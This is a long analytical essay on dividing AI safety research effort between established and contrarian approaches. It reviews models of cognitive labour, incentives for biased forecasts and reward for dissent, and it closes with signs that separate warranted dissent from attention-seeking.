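The community's total chance of success is highest when one more researcher would add the same amount to either approach's chance. Suppose k = 0.05 and all 100 researchers choose the stronger approach. The hundredth adds about 0.0002 to that approach's chance of success, but would add about 0.01, roughly forty times as much, as the first researcher on the weaker one. The difference shrinks as researchers move, and disappears when about 63 are on the stronger approach and 37 on the weaker. The total chance of success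 is then 0.84, compared with 0.70 if nobody moves.

With k = 0.01, nobody should leave the main approach, because the hundredth person adds 0.0026 to it and would add only 0.0020 to the weaker one.

| k | Best split (stronger, weaker) | Chance of success | Chance if all choose the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100, 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | 81, 19 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 0.05 | 63, 37 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
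| 0.10 | 56, 44 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

### What neglectedness adds to the argument

Contrarians often argue that their subject is neglected, meaning that few people work on it. In this model, the next researcher does more good on the weaker approach when

k × (n − m) > ln(0.7 / 0.2) ≈ 1.25

Neglectedness is the n − m in this formula. If 95 people work on interpretability and five on something else, the difference is 90. That is enough if k is 0.05, which requires a difference of 25, but not if k is 0.01, which requires 125. Headcount must therefore be combined with estimates of how crowded the main approach has become and how good the alternative is. A contrarian could support a high k by pointing to teams that keep publishing nearly the same result within weeks of each other.

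The weaker approach's ceiling matters much more in an uncrowded field. With k = 0.05, at least one person should work on the weaker approach unless its ceiling is below about 0.5%. With k = 0.01, nobody should work on it unless its ceiling is above about 26%.

The number of people working on an approach also matters more than their share of the field. If the field grew to 1,000 researchers and k stayed at 0.05, the ideal split would be nearly equal, but a split of 900 to 100 would do almost as well because both approaches would be close to their ceilings. Agent foundations' falling share of conference papers is therefore weak evidence of neglect. A better question is whether eight papers a year is enough to find out if the idea works.

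People who disagree about which approach is stronger may still agree about most of the allocation. A contrarian who swaps the two ceilings will want 63 people on their own approach and 37 on the established one. Both sides then want at least 37 people on each approach and disagree about the other 26.

### Why ambitious researchers might spread out

Nobody assigns scientists to approaches in this way, and researchers who each choose the approach most likely to succeed will all choose the same one. Kitcher suggests that ambition could help. Suppose the researchers want a prize that goes to whoever solves the problem, and everyone on the successful approach has an equal chance of winning it. With k = 0.05, each researcher has a 0.70% chance of winning if all 100 are on the stronger approach. The first to switch to the weaker approach has a 0.98% chance, so that researcher has a reason to switch.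 Researchers keep switching until 89 are on the stronger approach and 11 on the weaker, and the community's chance of success is 0.78.

That is more than half of the possible improvement, and nobody intended it. The community needs researchers to compare how much they would add to each approach. They compare their average chances of winning instead, so too few leave the main one.

Kitcher also considers approaches that progress slowly until enough people join. Suppose an approach needs 20 people to reach its ceiling and achieves very little with one or two. A person who left the main approach alone would have about a 0.15% chance of the prize, so they would stay. If six left together, each would have about a 0.72% chance, slightly better than staying. Kitcher therefore sees some use in laboratory directors who can take their students with them. A funder considering such an approach should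 ask how many people would move at once, because a grant for one person might achieve almost nothing.

Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, by which the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) treats the rule as a way of distributing effort for society's benefit. Strevens compared it with paying scientists according to how much they add to their project's chance of success. The priority rule sends more people to the project with the better prospects, which Strevens considers closer to the ideal when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little. (Felipe Romero replied in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) that the rule also discourages replication.)

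Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that these results require every researcher to know how many people work on each project and to agree on how each project's chance of success rises with effort. They simulated 500 researchers choosing between an easier and a harder project. When everyone could see what all the others were doing, most chose the harder one, which was best for the community. When they could see only colleagues within about half the maximum distance, most chose the easier one, and when they could see still less, nobody chose the harder one. A researcher who sees only a few of the people on a project will overestimate how much it needs another.

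Disagreement about how hard the projects were had a smaller effect, leading between 1% and 12% of the 500 researchers to wrongly choose the easier project. With only 50 researchers, though, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one. Ambition can therefore also lead too many people to leave the main approach, at least in a small field. AI safety researchers disagree widely about which methods will work, and many of those inside companies don't publish what they are doing, so careers and prestige alone are unlikely to produce the right split.

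Muldoon and Weisberg also question what a 0.7 chance of success means. Phlogiston chemistry was wrong, so it never had any chance of explaining chemical reactions. They think such figures can only be bets, which is another reason people will disagree about them.

### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models research as a walk across an unknown map. This is closer to most research than a choice between two approaches that everyone can already describe. Each of the map's 10,201 squares represents one way of studying a topic, and nearby squares represent similar methods. A square's height is the importance of what a researcher would learn there. Most of the map is flat, but it has two hills. The model has three kinds of researcher. Followers prefer neighbouring squares that others have already tried and found better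 than their own, mavericks prefer squares that nobody has tried, and controls ignore everyone else.

Mavericks did far better than the others. Ten of them found both hilltops in 99% of runs, but ten followers never did. In 1,000 steps, 400 followers explored 17% of the squares on the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28% in half the time. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks were also helping followers who had got stuck. But moving used no resources in the model, and they suspected that real mavericks need more money and equipment, so they recommended a few mavericks among many followers.

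The comparison was unfair because of two mistakes in the computer code, which Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) identified in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. On flat ground, followers stepped back and forth between the same two squares forever, because the program let them return to a square that was no better than the one they were on. The controls stood still 98% of the time. Alexander and colleagues corrected both mistakes and reran the simulations.

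| Ten researchers | Found both hilltops, 2009 | Average steps, 2009 | Found both hilltops, 2015 | Average steps, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The averages cover only the runs that found both. In the corrected version, people who ignored their colleagues did best, and mavericks had no clear advantage over followers. Mavericks didn't help the followers either. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so any overall gain came from the mavericks' own work.

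Alexander and colleagues also doubt that one simple map can support general advice. On more complicated maps, where the value of one choice depends on many others, copying a colleague's successful change sometimes didn't help. Mavericks are especially vulnerable to other researchers' mistakes because they avoid whatever others have tried. If the first person to try a good method wrongly reports that it is useless, mavericks may not discover the error for a very long time.

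*Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science* (Thoma 2013) makes a better case for mixing types of researchers. Thoma thought it unrealistic that followers repeat others' work so much, so researchers in this model avoid it when they can. Explorers look for methods as different as possible from everyone else's, while extractors look for something new close to the best results so far. When researchers could move only one square at a time, groups of only explorers usually did best, partly because squares that had already been visited blocked the extractors' way. When researchers could see and move up to ten squares away, a group with 40% explorers found 77% of the value on the map in 100 rounds, compared with 64% for extractors alone and 39% for explorers alone.

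In these mixed groups, explorers found the hills and extractors worked out the details. This division of labour works only if extractors can see what explorers found, which MIRI's secrecy about its optimisation project largely prevented. Explorers' discoveries were also less valuable on average than extractors', so few people would choose to explore without an extra reward for novelty.

Every group was slower when its members could see the whole map. The extractors all went to the best hill anyone had found and neglected the other one. A field whose members all read the same forums could neglect a promising approach in the same way.

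### How long to keep an unpopular idea alive

A field can have people working on several approaches and still drop the right one too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this with stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, and on the usual account researchers then gave up the idea for about thirty years. But Palmer's staining method was poor at revealing the bacteria that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later identified.

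One unlucky result can do a lot of damage. Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. In a trial of ten patients, there is about a 17% chance that the new treatment cures four or fewer. If everyone hears this result and returns to the old treatment, nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If five teams each run this trial before hearing from each other, the chance that all five get such a poor result is about one in 8,000.

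*New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg, 2010) describes Zollman's simulations of this problem, in which scientists learn from their own experiments and from the colleagues they are in contact with. Scientists arranged in a ring, each hearing only from two neighbours, reached the truth more often than those who heard from everybody. But in groups of ten, those who heard from everybody were about five times as fast when they did reach it.

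Zollman concluded that a community needs to stay varied long enough to test its options fairly, and then needs to agree. Either stubborn scientists or limited communication can preserve that variety. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman warns that combining the two is worse than having either alone, because people may never agree. Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise note that whatever keeps a field varied can also delay its agreement on a good theory.

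Later work weakened both the history and the recommendation to communicate less. In 2021 Bartosz Radomski, Dunja Šešelja and Kim Naumann searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial explanation. Palmer's result may have helped to keep them from returning to it, but it can't have been why they abandoned it. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested the simulations in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that less communication helped only when the problem was especially hard, for instance when there were few scientists and the two options were nearly equal.

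Researchers need to try an idea more than once before giving it a lower priority, as Google DeepMind's team did with sparse autoencoders.

### Should a field tolerate fringe theories?

Some philosophers would extend this patience to ideas that nearly all experts consider absurd. Gradowski (2024), in *Fringe Theories*, argues that scientists' hostility to such ideas has repeatedly delayed discoveries. Sailors reported glowing seas for centuries, including 235 times between 1915 and 1993, and scientists routinely attributed the reports to hallucination. In 2005 researchers confirmed one of the reports with old satellite data. In 1879 zoologists dismissed as "absurd" the suggestion that birds sense the earth's magnetic field, and a decisive experiment with robins came only in 1966.

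Gradowski defines tolerance as letting people investigate an idea without requiring anyone to believe it. The obvious objection is cost, since there are far more fringe theories than laboratories and most of the theories fail. Gradowski replies that independent researchers usually pay for this work themselves, that mainstream teams already waste money repeating each other's studies, and that we can conclude little from the failure of ideas that never had a fair trial.

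The last reply also works against Gradowski. If most fringe ideas never had a fair trial, nobody knows how many would have succeeded, and we can't work it out from a list of famous successes. Independent funding also answers only part of the objection, since an idea that needs experts and equipment takes them away from other work. In the example with k = 0.05, a rival with less than a 0.5% chance of working should get none of the 100 researchers. Gradowski makes a good case against ridiculing people or blocking their work, but a much weaker one for funding them.

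Tolerating an idea can also do harm when people start to rely on it. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki took seriously the false theory that HIV doesn't cause AIDS. Had it rejected that theory, antiretroviral drugs might have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Gradowski acknowledges this harm and admits that tolerating a theory can lead to believing it. A government can avoid the harm if it distinguishes, as Laudan did, between pursuing a theory and accepting it.

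### What the models leave out for AI safety

A short deadline can remove the case for leaving in the worked example. Suppose k = 0.05 represents ten years of research, with each year contributing 0.005. If very capable AI systems will arrive in two years, k is only 0.01 and all 100 researchers should stay on the stronger approach. Leaving begins to make sense at about two and a half years. Kitcher similarly allows that dividing work between theories may be a mistake if acting immediately is valuable enough. This seems to count against contrarians who think time is short, but many of them also think the established approach has a very low ceiling, in which case they should still leave.

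Kitcher also assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. A chemist can check a proposed molecular structure, but an alignment method may pass every available test and fail on a more capable system. Adding another approach then raises the chance of false reassurance as well as the chance of success. More than one safety method can also be right. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses half, together they miss 5%, provided their errors are independent. A weaker method can be worth developing just because it fails in different cases.

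In the 100-researcher example, more work never makes things worse, but real safety research might also make AI more capable, or persuade a company to release a system it should have held back. At the best split with k = 0.05, one more researcher raises the chance of success by only about 0.15 percentage points. If that person's work raises the chance of a disaster by more than this, they shouldn't join, however neglected the approach is.

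The models also mostly leave out how science is really funded, which critics have faulted, according to *The division of cognitive labor* (2018). In AI safety, a few donors and companies pay for much of the research, so they have some of the power that Kitcher gives to an imaginary ruler. They could fund 20 people to work on an alternative without waiting for ambition to draw researchers to it, but they could also all make the same mistake.

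Results that transfer between approaches may matter most. Suppose each researcher's work on one approach is worth half as much to the other, because both need the same tools and test models. With k = 0.05, the best split becomes 75 to 25, but it raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point over keeping everyone on the stronger approach. Without transfer, the gain was 14 points. Formal verification benefited from this kind of transfer when an ordinary language model wrote the proofs.

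A chemist commenting on the forum post about Kitcher argued that it hardly mattered whether chemists favoured phlogiston or the rival theory, because both sides ran experiments to tell the two apart. The post's author replied with a counterexample, the extinction of the dinosaurs. A geologist who suspects volcanoes digs in different places from one who suspects a meteorite, and if everyone had been satisfied with the meteorite explanation, nobody would have found out what the volcanoes contributed. Contrarians in AI safety have a stronger claim to people and money when their views would lead them to do research that others would not.

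## How rewards for attention distort research claims

Ambition can help a field by drawing researchers away from a crowded approach, as Kitcher suggested, but it does harm when it distorts their claims. Researchers can work on an approach that is unlikely to succeed without exaggerating its chances, but those who want attention may gain by predicting something they don't expect to happen.

Suppose a magazine asks 100 experts whether a new safety method will work, and all of them privately give it an 80% chance. Those who turn out to be right will share 100 points of publicity. If everyone says yes, each expert can expect 0.8 points. A lone expert who says no has a 20% chance of getting all 100 points, and so can expect 20. Others will switch to no until 80 say yes and 20 say no, when both answers bring one point on average. The magazine's readers would then see a divided field, although all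 100 experts agree.

Penalties for mistakes would reduce this distortion. If experts lose one point for a wrong answer, about 13 of them say no instead of 20, but it would take a penalty of 32 points to deter the first expert from saying no. In practice, people often forget who was alone in being wrong, so the penalty may be close to zero.

### Forecasters paid for publicity

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model of this kind for economists who predict growth. All the forecasters in it know the same probabilities. Their employers pay them for accuracy, which helps a firm plan, and for the publicity that comes from having the right forecast, which a firm has to share with any other that gave the same one. The forecasters then spread out according to

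number forecasting x = P × f(x) / (k + r × x²)

Here x is the distance from the average expected outcome, f(x) is the probability of an outcome at that distance, and P is the value of the publicity. Employers give accuracy a weight of r relative to publicity, and k makes the numbers add up to the total. If r is zero, forecasters spread out in proportion to the probabilities, like the 80 and 20 experts. As r rises, their forecasts move closer to the average. If employers differ, those who care most about publicity get the most extreme forecasts.

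Laster and colleagues tested whether wanting publicity affects forecasts, using 1,197 forecasts of American growth that 129 firms gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected industrial corporations to want accuracy, because they use forecasts for planning, and independent forecasters to want publicity, because they need clients. The independents' forecasts differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for the corporations. The independents also made the largest errors. The consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, and none of the four firms that outperformed it in the first ten years did so in the next nine.

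The type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus. Overconfidence could also explain the pattern, since people who trust their own judgement too much may be more likely to start their own firms. Laster and colleagues call their evidence indirect and mention Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann's rival suggestion that forecasters are sincerely overconfident.

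Ehrbeck and Waldmann also measured how useful dissenting forecasts were. When a forecaster predicted an interest rate 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) further above the previous month's consensus, their error rose by 5.6 to 7.9 basis points. So more than half of a typical departure from the consensus was a mistake, but the rest was real information that a reader who ignored all dissenters would have missed.

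Forecasters may get publicity without ever being right. Laster and colleagues describe a "Rolodex hypothesis", in which reporters keep calling the same permanent optimist or pessimist because they want an extreme view. Newspapers also have a reason not to name the worst forecasters in their surveys. Firms supply the forecasts free in return for exposure, and might stop if it embarrassed them.

Forecasting contests create a similar incentive. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) notes that under the usual scoring, a contestant who cares only about winning does best by giving untruthful predictions. The winner of a 2022 contest, quoted in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), admitted structuring answers "to maximize my probability of winning". One way to do this is to bet on a single event that affects many questions. An honest forecaster who is unsure who will win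 an election averages over both results, but a contestant who wants first prize can answer every question as if one party had already won, and will probably finish near the top or near the bottom. Many forecasts about AI similarly depend on how fast it improves, so a person who assumes one speed in every answer could look skilled on twenty questions because of one lucky guess.

### When surprise pays too well

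The economist Xuanye Wang (2024), in *Long run consequence of p-hacking*, models a field in which researchers can also distort the evidence. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result looks strong enough to publish. In the model, the field is deciding between theories A and B, and A is true. Researchers take turns choosing a project that, if it succeeds, multiplies the odds in favour of B by some factor. Projects with more extreme factors are less likely to succeed, but researchers earn more for results that change the field's beliefs more.

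Once nearly everyone believes theory A, another result in its favour changes opinion very little, so researchers have to support the rival theory B to be well rewarded. The more confident the field is in A, the stronger their evidence for B has to be. If the field gives A a 90% chance, a result that multiplies the odds on B by 10 lowers that to 47.4%. If the field gives A 99.9%, the same result lowers it only to 99%, and making the two theories equally likely would take a factor of about 1,000. A project seeking evidence that strong will almost certainly fail, so researchers attempt it only if the reward for surprise grows fast enough to compensate.

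P-hacking adds the same small amount to every project's chance of success, and readers don't allow for it. Suppose an extreme project in favour of B has a 0.01% chance of succeeding without p-hacking, and p-hacking adds one percentage point. About 99% of the successes would then come from p-hacking, but readers would treat each one as extremely strong evidence for B. Wang proves that if rewards grow fast enough, the field has no chance of settling on the truth, however little p-hacking there is. If rewards grow slowly enough, or have a ceiling, a little p-hacking does no lasting harm.

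In this model, the field reaches the truth even if everyone chases surprises, as long as no one p-hacks. The result therefore supports checking startling claims as much as it supports not making them. The model probably exaggerates the danger, because researchers tend to check startling results first, which should make those results harder to fake than modest ones. Wang says that repeated extreme reversals are rare in science, but suggests that the model may explain some swings of opinion on social media, where a blogger can easily overstate evidence and gain a following. Alignment research falls between science and social media, since much of it appears first on forums and independent replication seems rare.

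### People who called the big one

In 2006 the economist Nouriel Roubini warned an audience at the International Monetary Fund of a housing crash and a deep recession. Many people dismissed the warning, and Roubini became famous when it came true. Keohane (2011), in *That guy who called the big one?*, lists some of Roubini's later predictions. In January 2009 Roubini said oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year just under $80. In March Roubini said the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year, but it finished above 1,115.

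Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. People who overreact to a hunch or a single striking fact predict them often, and are occasionally right.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anything above 2 is extreme. Most forecasters see a clue equal to the outcome plus a random error with the same standard deviation. A careful forecaster predicts half the clue, which is the most accurate forecast. Another overreacts and predicts the full value of the clue. A third, much rarer kind has perfect information.

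| Forecaster | Extreme predictions per 10,000 | Correct extreme predictions | Share correct | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 23 | 14 | 61% | 0.5 |
| Overreacting | 786 | 145 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Perfectly informed | 228 | 228 | 100% | 0 |

The overreacting forecaster makes ten times as many correct extreme predictions as the careful one, but has twice the squared error. If 1% of forecasters are perfectly informed and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds, a single correct extreme prediction comes from an overreacting forecaster almost 90% of the time and from a perfectly informed one about 3% of the time. Readers could soon tell the forecasters apart if they also saw each one's failed extreme predictions.

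The results of Denrell and Fang's two laboratory experiments were consistent with their model. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that people remember wild bets that succeed, although the people who make such bets are on average the worst predictors. Personality seemed to explain the wild predictions in the laboratory, but outside the laboratory people may also make them for television ratings.

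They then examined economists' forecasts in a *Wall Street Journal* survey from July 2002 to July 2005. They called an outcome extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average prediction. The analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of extreme outcomes, six, had the worst overall record, with forecasts that missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, raised his forecasts for inflation and growth after a jeans maker told him it couldn't meet demand for $250 jeans. Sohn was right and came first in the survey, but in the two previous rounds he had placed 43rd and 49th out of 55.

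The data are much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of forecasters, because they cover only three years and the economists were predicting the same few quantities in one economy. Someone who expected high inflation throughout could be right several times because of a single turn of events. On the website Daily Speculations, the investor Victor Niederhoffer also complained that the data were old and few, and that Denrell and Fang had used a measure unfamiliar to him. He thought the correlation of 0.53 they found between that measure and forecasters' average error would tend to appear by chance.

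Another contributor to Daily Speculations, Rudolf Hauser, pointed out that someone might have predicted the 2008 financial collapse for good reasons but too early. In a three-year study that person would look like a bad forecaster, yet a client who listened might have avoided losses in the crash. Soares's warning of a sharp left turn could also look wrong for years and still be right, but someone who is wrong can make the same defence.

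Denrell said he and Fang chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Laster and colleagues list the *Wall Street Journal* among the publications that write about the winner of their own forecasting surveys. Some of the forecasters may have made risky forecasts on purpose, so we can't use the survey to tell bad judgement from a reasonable attempt to get into the newspaper.

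### Judging people by the disasters they predicted

Audiences make the problem worse when they look up forecasts only after something dramatic has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster used all the available information, while another added 2.5 to every forecast. Across all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the biased one's was 2.51. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecaster did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35.

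Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping forecasts by what people predicted, not by what happened. To judge someone who foresaw a crash, we should look at every time they predicted one. They also mention six scientists whom an Italian court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were cleared only in 2015. If experts expect to be punished for missing a disaster but not for a false alarm, they have a reason to overstate the danger.

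Histories of science overrepresent successful dissenters in the same way. Suppose 1,000 scientists reject the accepted view in their fields and 2% of them are right. Later writers remember all 20 who were right and perhaps five of the 980 who were wrong. Someone who knows only those 25 stories will think that dissenters are right 80% of the time. Keohane describes an earlier paper in which Denrell argued that people who study only successful firms notice that the founders persisted but miss the founders who persisted and failed. Wegener was right about continental drift and kept defending it despite ridicule, but many people with worthless theories have also persisted.

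Denrell's claim that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke is too strong when applied to science. He was mostly discussing markets, where luck matters a great deal, and he contrasted them with a 100-metre race, which nobody wins without skill. Marshall and Warren identified a bacterium that other researchers could look for, so they did more than guess correctly about ulcers. Their success is good evidence that they could do that kind of research, but much weaker evidence for any unrelated unpopular opinion they might hold.

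### Pressure in the other direction

Many scientists think research is too cautious. Ogbunu (2026), an evolutionary biologist, made this complaint in a magazine column, and several studies support parts of it.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024) argue in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* that scientists avoid risky projects, even though everyone says they want more of them, because colleagues elsewhere see a researcher's results but not the work behind them. If a project produces nothing, those colleagues can't tell whether the researcher tried something difficult or was lazy. Rewarding both kinds of researcher equally would give people no reason to work hard, so a field rewards publications, which makes projects that may produce nothing less attractive. The field could compensate with enormous rewards for great discoveries, but most researchers don't want their livelihoods to depend on luck.

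In their numerical example, a researcher chooses a level of risk r and a level of effort e, both between 0 and 1. The chance of a publishable result is e × (1 − r), and such a result is worth r on average, so expected output is

e × r × (1 − r)

This is highest at full effort and a risk of one half, where it equals 0.25. The reward system that researchers would choose for themselves gives about 0.203, or 19% less, because they work less hard and take less risk. If the community could see effort, it could reward everyone who worked hard equally, whatever they found, and they would have no reason to avoid risk.

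The 19% comes from invented formulas and isn't an estimate for real science. The model also assumes that all scientists are identical and that each has one project. Gross and Bergstrom prove only for a special case that risk-taking falls too low, though they expect this to hold more widely. Curry's *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* questions the underlying assumption that scientists who take more risks are more likely to make important discoveries. Funders can still act on the argument. A funder who follows a small alignment project closely can tell a well-run failure from idleness, and can fund the same people again.

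Caution could also spread without anyone choosing it. In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O’Connor (2017) explores whether the way research groups form, grow and dissolve works against risky science. If groups that publish steadily survive and train more students, a field will gradually fill with people who learned to work that way.

Peer review may have a similar effect. *Choose Your Moments* notes that funding agencies typically rely on a simple average of reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to score consistently high. For example, a proposal that two reviewers score 5 and two score 1 will lose to one that all four score 4, even if the first was the better choice.

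The largest body of evidence concerns citations. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) examined 1,056,936 articles from 2001 across all disciplines. It counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. Novel papers tended to be recognized late and were less likely to be among the most cited in the short term. They also typically appeared in journals with lower impact factors (roughly, the average number of recent citations per article) than expected. A funder who looks only at prestigious journals and early citations would therefore tend to undervalue novel papers.

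Citing an unusual combination of journals, however, is different from dissenting. A paper can combine chemistry and sociology without contradicting anyone, and an attack on sparse autoencoders would probably cite the same journals and conferences as the work it attacks. The study shows that unfamiliar combinations take time to find an audience, which probably affects contrarians who borrow from other fields more than those who criticise their own.

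In a review of the evidence, Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers conclude that it suggests funding is biased against risky science, and they blame demands for quick results and the use of citation counts. One of their main examples is Katalin Karikó, who struggled in her career while doing pioneering research on messenger RNA drugs. She is another dissenter we remember because she succeeded. Her case shows that reviewers can make a serious mistake, but not how often they do, because people rarely write about the proposals reviewers were right to reject.

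These pressures can easily exist together, because making an unusual claim takes much less time and carries much less risk than doing unusual research. A researcher who writes a provocative essay may lose only an afternoon if nobody agrees, while one who spends three years on an unorthodox method and fails has a gap in their publications. The easiest way to get attention without risking a career is therefore to do conventional research and make dramatic claims about it, or to attack an approach without building an alternative. Neither does much to increase the variety of work in a field.

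### When people accuse dissenters of seeking attention

It is easy to accuse a researcher of seeking attention, and the accusation is hard to disprove because outsiders can seldom find out what the researcher would have done without an audience. A sincerely overconfident forecaster can make the same forecasts as one who is deliberately seeking publicity, as the dispute over economists showed.

Suppose 100 researchers privately doubt a popular method, 90 because of the evidence and 10 because they enjoy the attention. If colleagues routinely call critics attention-seekers, two thirds of the sincere doubters might keep quiet, while the 10 attention-seekers carry on because they like controversy. The share of attention-seekers among the remaining critics rises from 10% to 25%. Anyone who examines those critics will find more evidence for the accusation, even though the accusation helped to produce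 that evidence.

Researchers also hear from 40 critics instead of 100, so the method appears to have more support than it has. Newcomers who take the silence of the other 60 as agreement may support the method too, much as in an information cascade. Junior researchers probably have the most reason to keep quiet, since they depend on senior colleagues for jobs and references.

Accusations about motives can also distract from a good criticism. Niederhoffer rightly objected that Denrell and Fang's three years of data were too little, but he also suggested that Harvard would welcome their study because it fitted an egalitarian belief that success is due to luck. Harvard's beliefs have no bearing on whether the study had enough data.

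### Does AI safety reward dissent?

None of these studies measured rewards for dissent in AI safety, and direct evidence seems scarce. The few relevant cases are mixed. Open Philanthropy first gave MIRI much less than the amount under consideration, but increased its support for MIRI's unorthodox research after one very positive review. A former OpenAI employee described researchers avoiding projects they didn't expect the company to approve, which is pressure to conform. Journalists quote critics of alignment research, but this doesn't show that the critics gained anything or chose their views to get quoted.

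Who counts as a dissenter also depends on the audience. Someone who says that advanced AI poses little danger is a contrarian on the Alignment Forum, but may hold the usual view among their colleagues at a software company. A person can win attention from one audience by seeming brave for disagreeing with another, even if the second audience's opinion doesn't affect their career.

Researchers could measure some of this fairly easily by taking several hundred forum posts, hiding the authors and votes, and asking readers to rate separately how well each post is argued and how far it departs from common opinion. If unusual posts received more votes than ordinary ones of the same quality, that would be evidence of a reward for dissent, and fewer votes would suggest a penalty. Researchers could also follow the authors for several years to see whether they lose readers, invitations or grants after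 their bold predictions fail.

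## Signs that separate warranted dissent from attention-seeking

A funder can seldom be sure of a dissenter's motives, but can look at how they argue and test their case. Since vain people are sometimes right, the funder mainly needs to know whether the dissent is warranted, meaning that the direction deserves the people and money its supporters ask for. A dissenter with a good case will usually do most of the following:

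1. state the established view in terms its defenders accept
2. name the specific failure
3. make a dated prediction on which the two sides differ
4. compare the alternative with strong simple baselines
5. name a stopping condition, a result that would make them give up
6. publish negative results
7. claim no more than the evidence shows

Each of these signs takes time or reduces the attention a researcher gets, so people who mainly want attention have a reason to skip it. But people can fake all seven, and a sincere researcher may lack several.

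### Describing the view and its failure

An accurate summary of the established view is a sign of warranted dissent because it takes work and makes the view harder to ridicule. For example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks in 2025, so a critic who attacks that aim can get easy applause, but the criticism doesn't apply to the team. The simplest check is to ask a defender of the view to correct the summary. Critics can fake this sign by describing the view fairly at the start and then attacking a cruder version, so readers should compare the summary with the objection. A language model can also write a decent summary in seconds, so a good summary is weaker evidence that the critic understands the view. Sincere outsiders may fail this test because they don't know the field's vocabulary, and sometimes the defenders disagree so much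 that no summary would satisfy them all.

One sign of warranted dissent is that the critic names a specific failure. Nobody can check the claim that "interpretability doesn't scale" until the critic says which tool fails, on what task and by how much. Defenders may fix a specific failure and leave the critic with nothing to argue about, so someone who wants to keep the argument going does better with a vague complaint. People usually fake this sign by presenting a real but trivial failure as typical. But a sincere researcher may suspect a problem for months before they can construct a clear example of it.

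### Predictions and baselines

A bold prediction brings publicity immediately, but the embarrassment of being wrong comes later, and only if people remember the prediction. Setting a date makes the prediction easier to remember. It must also be a prediction the two sides disagree about. Predicting that AI models will still sometimes lie in 2028 risks little, because nearly everyone agrees.

Suppose the team that wants to check AI agents' plans against a list of rules predicts that, by the end of 2027, its checker will catch at least 30% of the harmful plans that an ordinary AI monitor misses. If the team gives this a 70% chance and its critics give it 20%, a success would multiply the odds that the team is right rather than its critics by 3.5, and a failure would multiply them by 0.375.

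People can fake a good prediction record by making many predictions and mentioning only the ones that came true. Denrell and Fang's work on forecasters is a reason to ask for the complete list. Theorists often have nothing to predict about AI systems yet, but they can predict how their own research will go, such as which assumption they will remove from a theorem within 18 months.

Comparing an exciting new method with a simple baseline is risky for the researcher proposing it, because the baseline often wins. A researcher can easily fake the comparison by spending a month improving the new method and an afternoon on the baseline. Researchers also do this by accident, as happened with sparse autoencoders. Letting someone who prefers the baseline tune it, with the same amount of time and computing power, helps make the comparison fair. Early theoretical work may have nothing to compare, but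 a reader can still ask whether a simpler, known result leads to the same conclusion.

### Stopping conditions, failures and modest claims

A dissenter who enjoys the argument has little reason to say what would make them give it up, and may instead name a condition that can never be met or that only they can judge. A funder can make the condition more credible by choosing an outside judge and withholding the second year's money until the judge reports. If a theory is young, perhaps nobody knows which result would be decisive, but its supporters could agree to a time limit and an outside review instead. MIRI ended its optimisation project without having named a condition, so the lack of one doesn't prove that someone will never stop.

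Publishing negative results is some evidence that a dissenter isn't just seeking attention, because such results weaken their case and usually attract few readers. A dissenter can fake openness by reporting a minor failure and hiding the important ones, but this is harder if they published a list of planned experiments beforehand. Some sincere researchers also withhold failures, because an employer's lawyers object or the details would help someone build a dangerous system.

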